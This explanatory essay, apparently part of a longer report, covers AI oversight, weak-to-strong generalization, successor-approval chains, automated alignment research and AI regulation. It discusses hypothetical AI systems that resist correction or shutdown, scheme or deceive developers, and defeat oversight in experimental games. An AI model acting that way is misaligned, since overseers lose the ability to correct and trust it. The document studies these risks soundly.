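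People have often found ways to work on problems too complicated to hold in their heads. Few people can multiply ten-digit numbers mentally, but anyone who learned long multiplication can do it on paper. Notation, ordinary software and division of work have also extended what human teams can design. Someone who says that a design will always be too complicated for people is predicting that no such aid will ever be enough.

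The experiment is also becoming harder to run. It needs skilled researchers who don't know the AI's answer and don't use AI themselves. Once a company publishes a method, or a rumour about it spreads, people who seem to rediscover it may be following a hint. Fewer researchers work without AI each year, so evidence about what unaided people can do is getting scarcer as the question starts to matter.

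### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A case from theoretical computer science involving a kind of puzzle called 3-SAT shows how these difficulties arise in practice. For example, a host choosing guests might have to satisfy at least one part of every condition on a list, where a typical condition is "invite Ana, or leave out Ben, or invite Carla". With 30 possible guests there are about a billion guest lists, and each additional guest doubles that number.

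Researchers had found algorithms much faster than trying every list, but the time they needed still grew exponentially with the number of guests. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implied that no algorithm could avoid this growth in the worst case (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*).

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted it. According to Aaronson (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*) time, where *n* is the number of guests. The divisor √log *n* grows without limit, so the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of *n*. But the divisor grows very slowly, from about 3.7 for a million guests to only 5.3 for a trillion, so the discovery matters much more for theory than for practice.

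In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, in an output of 14 million tokens. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The paper carries the label "Human understanding: some parts".

AI clearly did this first, but several facts suggest that people could have done it too. A month after the two companies announced their results, Cook (2026) reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* an 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who describe it as "elementary and self-contained". Proofs of that length and style are well within what human mathematicians can discover.

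The result also drew largely on human ideas. Anthropic's paper cites 92 works, including recent research by people on the algebra of tensors and on how hard problems of this kind are. A person could also have done the same amount of thinking. At three-quarters of a word per token, 14 million tokens come to about 10 million words, which a person writing 1,000 words an hour would produce in about five years of full-time work. Most people would not have reached the result in that many words, but a model might not reach it on another attempt either.

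None of this proves that people would have found the refutation on their own. Mazor and Pass already knew that the hypothesis was false and had examples of how to refute it, which removed the hardest part of the search. They also used ChatGPT "extensively" to study the problem and explore possible constructions, though they credit the main ideas to themselves.

The long human failure to refute the hypothesis also isn't strong evidence that people couldn't do it. Most experts expected it to be true and built other results on it, so relatively few can have spent years trying to refute it. To tell whether people could have succeeded, one would need to know how many seriously tried the right approach.

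The builder version is also harder to test on AI systems than on proofs. Mathematicians around the world could read the refutation and look for a simpler one. If an AI system found a better way to train models, its company would probably keep the method secret, and outsiders would never learn whether a human team could simplify it.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a claim that something could not be done, and researchers believed it largely because years of work had produced no counterexample. A claim that people could never build a particular AI system would rest on the same kind of evidence, but it would be less precise. Computer scientists could state exactly what the hypothesis ruled out, so a single algorithm was enough to refute it, whereas nobody has an equally exact description of what human researchers can do.

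## What each distinction implies for alignment and for rules

Developers and governments have to decide now how carefully to treat each new AI system, without an exact description of what human researchers can do. Much of that decision concerns alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals people intend. The level account and the construction account give different reasons why alignment might become harder beyond AGI.

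On the level account, danger grows with what a system can do, regardless of who made it. MIRI argues that a system able to finish long, difficult tasks must keep pursuing its goal when something gets in the way. If the goal is wrong, people who try to change it or switch the system off are obstacles too. Developers can retrain a weak system, but a system more capable than they are might stop them. MIRI also expects many alignment problems to appear only in systems that are already dangerous, so developers would have to solve them on the first attempt.

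The earlier example of two identical files supports this view, because running either would be equally dangerous, whoever made it.

If AGI and superintelligence are distinguished by how they can be built, the dividing line is the point where people can no longer judge the training signal or the design. Suppose reviewers catch 95% of a model's harmful answers during training and approve the other 5% by mistake. If the model's work becomes so specialised that they catch only 40%, training rewards harmful answers more often than it penalises them. The developers have then lost their means of correcting the model, even if it has not become more dangerous.

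The two accounts therefore concern different parts of the same risk. A system's ability largely determines how much harm it could do if its goals were wrong. How well people can judge its training and design affects how likely they are to notice this. Ability and ease of judging don't have to change together. For example, people can check a superhuman proof in Lean, but they may misjudge business advice from a system no more able than they are.

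### Supervising a more able system

Research on scalable oversight looks for ways a person or a weaker system can reliably supervise a stronger one. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists proposals including debate, self-critique and recursive reward modelling.

In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Suppose the judge has to decide whether a company is solvent but can't work through 300 pages of accounts. One system says the company is solvent, and the other disagrees, pointing out that page 212 counts the same payment twice. The judge then only has to check one page. The method works if disputes usually narrow to a point the judge can settle, and if winning is easier for the honest side.

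In recursive reward modelling, people train AI systems to help them evaluate work, then use these better evaluations to train a more capable system, which can help evaluate the next one.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes with ability in four games where one language model acted as overseer and another tried to defeat the oversight. In debates on one set of questions, more able judges did better, while more able debaters were no harder to judge. In code inspection, greater ability helped the model under inspection more than it helped the inspector. Whether oversight keeps up with ability therefore seems to depend on the task. The debate result assumes that the two debaters really oppose each other.

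### Weak teachers and strong students

Scalable oversight is meant to improve the supervisor's judgement, while research on weak-to-strong generalization studies what a strong model learns when that judgement stays poor.

In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with a small model in place of a human supervisor. They trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as able as GPT-2, which was four years older. GPT-4 did better than the smaller model. It came close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks when the training method encouraged it to keep its own confident answers where they differed from the smaller model's. It improved much less when the task was to predict which chatbot replies people would prefer.

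Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best score − teacher's score)

The "best score" is the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the best score is 80%, the PGR is 10/20 = 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher.

A student can beat its teacher because it has already learned a lot in pretraining. The teacher's answers indicate which task to do, and the real pattern in them may be easier to learn than the mistakes are to memorise. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses this mathematically for small networks. With plenty of data, the student corrects the teacher's labels early in training but can get worse if training continues too long. With little data, the student overfits (fits the noise in its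 examples), and whether this does any harm depends on the amount of data.

By 2026, AI agents could do some of this research. In April, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, compared agents with human researchers on a small version of the problem. The teacher had about half a billion weights and the student had four billion, and they had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the paper's researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

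The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding, but another worked on mathematics and not on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on a much larger model with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect that they failed to draw out the larger model's knowledge, and that the agents' ideas tend to depend on features of the models and data the agents worked with.

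The student gained most of its abilities in pretraining, so these results don't show that weak teachers can give a model new abilities. Alignment may not require that, because people who supervise a superhuman system may need only to direct abilities it already has.

It is harder to know whether the method has worked. Wen and colleagues could calculate a PGR because they had the correct answers. If people supervised a system on questions that no human could answer, they wouldn't know the best score, so they couldn't tell a PGR of 0.23 from one of 0.97. Human mistakes may also be less random than a small model's. If every supervisor has the same misconception, the student may learn it as part of the task.

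### Trusting a successor

The supervisor may also be an AI system that is designing its own replacement. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) suggested that humans might build a generally intelligent system that then creates or becomes a superintelligence, rather than building one directly. The result would then depend on how well the first system reasoned about its successor.

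An AI system can't check a more capable successor by working out what it would do in every situation. If it could, it would already be as capable as the successor. Researchers call this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, and call reasoning about a more intelligent agent Vingean reflection. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Vingean reflection*, gives the example of Deep Blue. Its programmers didn't know which moves it would make against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but they knew how it searched for moves, so they had good reason to believe it would try to win.

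An AI system might want stronger grounds than the programmers had, such as a mathematical proof that its successor is safe. Suppose both systems act only when they can prove that an action is safe, and both use the same rules of proof. The first system would like to reason as follows:

1. My successor will act only if it has proved that the action is safe.
2. Whatever my successor proves is true.
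3. Therefore, my successor's actions will be safe.

Because the two systems share their rules, the second step amounts to "whatever I can prove is true". Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that a system that can do basic arithmetic can prove "if I can prove P, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove. If it could prove this for every statement, it could prove false ones too. So the first system can't approve in advance all the proofs its successor might find.

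A self-modifying AI could approve a successor with weaker rules of proof, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* introduced research from 2013 by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff on designs that could approve very similar successors with similar goals. Soares and Fallenstein say later work found partial solutions.

The Vingean principle applies to people as soon as they approve a system more able than themselves, even if they designed every part of it. It doesn't depend on formal logic, so it holds even though today's models don't base their actions on proofs and MIRI's *New report* (2015) concedes that real systems are unlikely to rely on them entirely. The level account correctly identifies this difficulty. The construction account identifies another, because when an AI system approves its successor, people have to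 trust the first system's judgement as well as the successor itself.

### A chain of generations

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes a plan in which such approvals form a chain. Agent 0 helps produce evidence that Agent 1 is safe, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on up to superintelligence. People delegate more of the work at each stage. The plan works only if Agent 0 is trustworthy and every later step succeeds.

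Let *p*₁ be the probability that the first new generation has the intended aims, *p*₂ the probability that the second has them if the first does, and so on. The probability that all ten generations have them is

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₁₀

If each generation passes on the intended aims with probability 0.98, independently of the others, the probability that the aims last through ten generations is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. Over 50 generations, it falls to about 0.36. For a 98% chance that the aims last through ten generations, developers would need a probability of about 0.998 for each generation.

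Developers might try to make each step easier by making it smaller. Engels and colleagues studied this trade-off with Elo ratings, like those given earlier for AlphaGo Zero. An overseer succeeds with probability 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)), where *d* is the other system's Elo lead in the game. Suppose the game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage when the two systems are equally able, and developers want to reach a system 400 points more able than the first overseer.

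| Number of steps | Increase in ability at each step | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 points | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 points | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 100 points | 85% | 52% |
| 10 | 40 points | 89% | 31% |

Two oversight steps are better than one, but ten are worse, because each step adds a chance to fail. Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight across a gap of 400 points in general ability would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate and 9.4% to 13.5% of the time in three other games. The rates were lower for larger gaps. These figures come from 2025 models playing games in which one side was trying to defeat oversight, so they aren't estimates of how often real training will fail.

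The 0.82 figure also depends on failures being independent and equally likely in every generation. If oversight gets harder as systems become more able, the risk of failure might be 2% in the first generation, 4% in the second and so on, reaching 20% in the tenth. The chain then succeeds only about 31% of the time. If people instead find and correct half of the failures before the next generation, the risk at each step falls from 2% to 1%, and the chain succeeds about 90% of the time.

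A shared cause of failure can make the whole chain more likely to succeed, because failures that occur together leave more cases in which nothing goes wrong. Suppose all ten generations rely on one alignment method that has a 98% chance of being sound. If it is sound, every generation succeeds, and if it isn't, every generation fails. The chain then succeeds 98% of the time, compared with 82% if each generation had an independent 98% chance of success.

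But shared causes also make it easy to overestimate the probability of success at each step. Suppose every new generation starts with a serious flaw, and developers run three checks that each miss it one time in ten. All three miss it one time in 1,000 if the checks are independent, but one time in ten if they have the same blind spot. Developers who wrongly assume independence will think ten generations have a 99% chance of success (0.999¹⁰). If the blind spot lets through each generation's flaw independently, the real chance is about 35% (0.9¹⁰).

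Bowkis and colleagues think this kind of mistake is likely when AI systems produce the evidence. Ten papers might each suggest that the next model is safe, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Copies of one AI system also share weights and training data, so they may overlook the same things.

The chain matters most if people can no longer judge the new systems themselves. As long as they can, they don't have to rely on Agent 6's evaluation of Agent 7, and a mistake about Agent 6 need not affect every later system.

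### Handing alignment research to AI

The case for using AI in alignment research starts from a shortage of time. Carlsmith argues that making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of work, and that human researchers are slow and scarce. If AI speeds up capabilities research but not alignment research, people may not finish the alignment work before they need it.

He proposes aiming first for an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI system that safely does alignment research at least as well as top human experts. This should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so people who could build one by themselves could also build the MVP and use its help. If they couldn't build an aligned superintelligence alone, the MVP might still make it possible.

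Human level matters in this plan because it is roughly where a system becomes able to do the research, and people hope they can still evaluate its work then. Jagged ability makes this less certain, because a model might become excellent at improving AI before it was much use at making AI safe. An alignment MVP doesn't require what Carlsmith calls "hand-off", when people stop playing any meaningful part in ensuring that the research is safe and good. They could let the research continue and step in when they found a problem.

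Carlsmith is most optimistic about research that people can evaluate by experiment or formal proof. He is less optimistic about conceptual research, where people mainly have to think about whether an argument is right. He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to develop better ways of evaluating conceptual research.

Experiments support the first part of this plan. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had found ways to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Depending on the failure, Claude's methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between a model's score on alignment tests and a perfect score. The methods also worked on tests that Claude hadn't seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large as those it had worked with.

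Claude closed an average of 85% of the gap on deception, while methods from six experienced safety researchers closed an average of 20%. The comparison favored Claude because it could test and improve its methods over many attempts and the researchers could not.

Anthropic also tested one link of the chain by having Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours and closed 65% of the safety gap, while the released version of Opus closed 72%. So a weaker model can improve a stronger model's alignment scores.

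However, Anthropic didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further reinforcement learning. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the full report, adds that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, think automation could go badly wrong in this kind of research, even if the AI systems have no hidden aims. The research requires judgements that people often make badly, such as how much a test on a small model reveals about a large one, or how to combine dozens of uncertain results into one estimate of risk. If people train AI systems by approving work that looks right, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that people don't notice.

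Other sciences have recovered from bad judgement through further experiments. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory persuaded them otherwise. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct a mistake that leads a company to release a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues recommend research on two problems they consider unsolved, which are how skill at easy-to-check tasks carries over to ones that are harder to check, and how oversight methods can combine uncertain evidence.

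Soares and Fallenstein also object that developers can't safely ask an AI system to solve the problem of preventing deception if the system has reasons to deceive them. Carlsmith agrees that scheming, in which an AI deliberately works against its developers' aims, would make the plan much harder. He thinks developers might avoid it, detect it, or get useful research even from a scheming system, though he calls the last option "quite scary".

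The evidence so far supports automating alignment research where a test can show whether an idea worked. It gives much less support to letting AI systems judge whether the tests are good enough, which is where people would most need help once they could no longer evaluate new systems themselves.

### Rules based on ability

The level account suggests that rules should depend on what a system can do. The leading companies' safety frameworks mostly take this approach. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sets thresholds for help with biological and chemical weapons, for cyberattacks and for AI self-improvement. When a model reaches a threshold, the company must have stronger safeguards in place.

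Three bills before the US Congress in late 2026 would make the government responsible for such decisions. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to establish a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
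- The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them.

MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on independent organisations for testing. The difference in timing matters too, because a company could use a powerful model for its own research for months before releasing it.

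Ability thresholds are only as reliable as the tests used to apply them, and nobody has a practical test of general superhuman intelligence. The large effect of software on GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score suggests that testers may underestimate a model if they don't find the best way to use it. A test of one model may also miss what a million copies could do together. Even an accurate test of ability wouldn't show whether people could still judge the next model's training.

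### Rules based on computing power

The amount of computation used to train a model is easier to measure than the model's ability, and a company can estimate it before training begins. Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also apply these duties to models below the threshold, and developers can argue that a model above it doesn't pose such a risk. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model.

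The main weakness of thresholds based on computing power is that better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less of it. If the amount needed falls to a sixth each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train would take about 3 × 10²³ two years later. Some of the 2026 Claude models that advanced the frontier took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so they would not count as frontier models in California based on computing power alone.

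A training threshold also doesn't count the computing power a model uses after training, when it reasons at length or runs as many copies. It fits neither account closely, because it measures ability only indirectly and doesn't distinguish a large training run that people designed from one that AI systems designed.

Some rules also depend on the company's size. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a federal draft from mid-2026 covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the original FRONTIER Act also varied its requirements by the developer's size. This spares small companies paperwork, but a revenue threshold could miss a well-funded laboratory that builds a powerful system and sells nothing.

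### Rules based on who does the research

The builder version suggests tracking how much AI research is done by AI. Company frameworks come close to this in their thresholds for self-improvement. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches the highest threshold if it can fully automate AI research. Signs of this would be a superhuman research agent or several months in which major improvements took a fifth as long as in 2024. In Google DeepMind's framework from the same year, one consideration is whether a model could replace any of the company's teams that work on improving AI, at about the same cost.

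Most of these thresholds measure what research a model could do rather than how much research it does. A company might keep its researchers even though a model could replace them, or it might delegate most of its research to a model that still makes serious mistakes. The difference matters because oversight depends on what people still check.

The SAFE AI Act goes further than the other two bills here. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". They think this would effectively let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. CAISI could also limit how quickly capabilities grow, or the inputs used to develop frontier models. Slower growth could give people more time to evaluate each generation of models before it helped build the next.

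A limit on automation would not cover human researchers who scale up a familiar method until it produces a system far above human level. It would also be hard to measure, because the automation figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish don't show whether people understand the work. A company could meet a requirement for human approval by having someone sign off on every experiment without being able to judge any of them. "Meaningful" oversight would have to include evidence that reviewers can find mistakes, such as how many known errors they catch.

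The bill's timing is a more immediate problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost at once, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. If the bill became law in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. The AI Futures Project expects AI to replace the best human AI researchers before the end of 2027.
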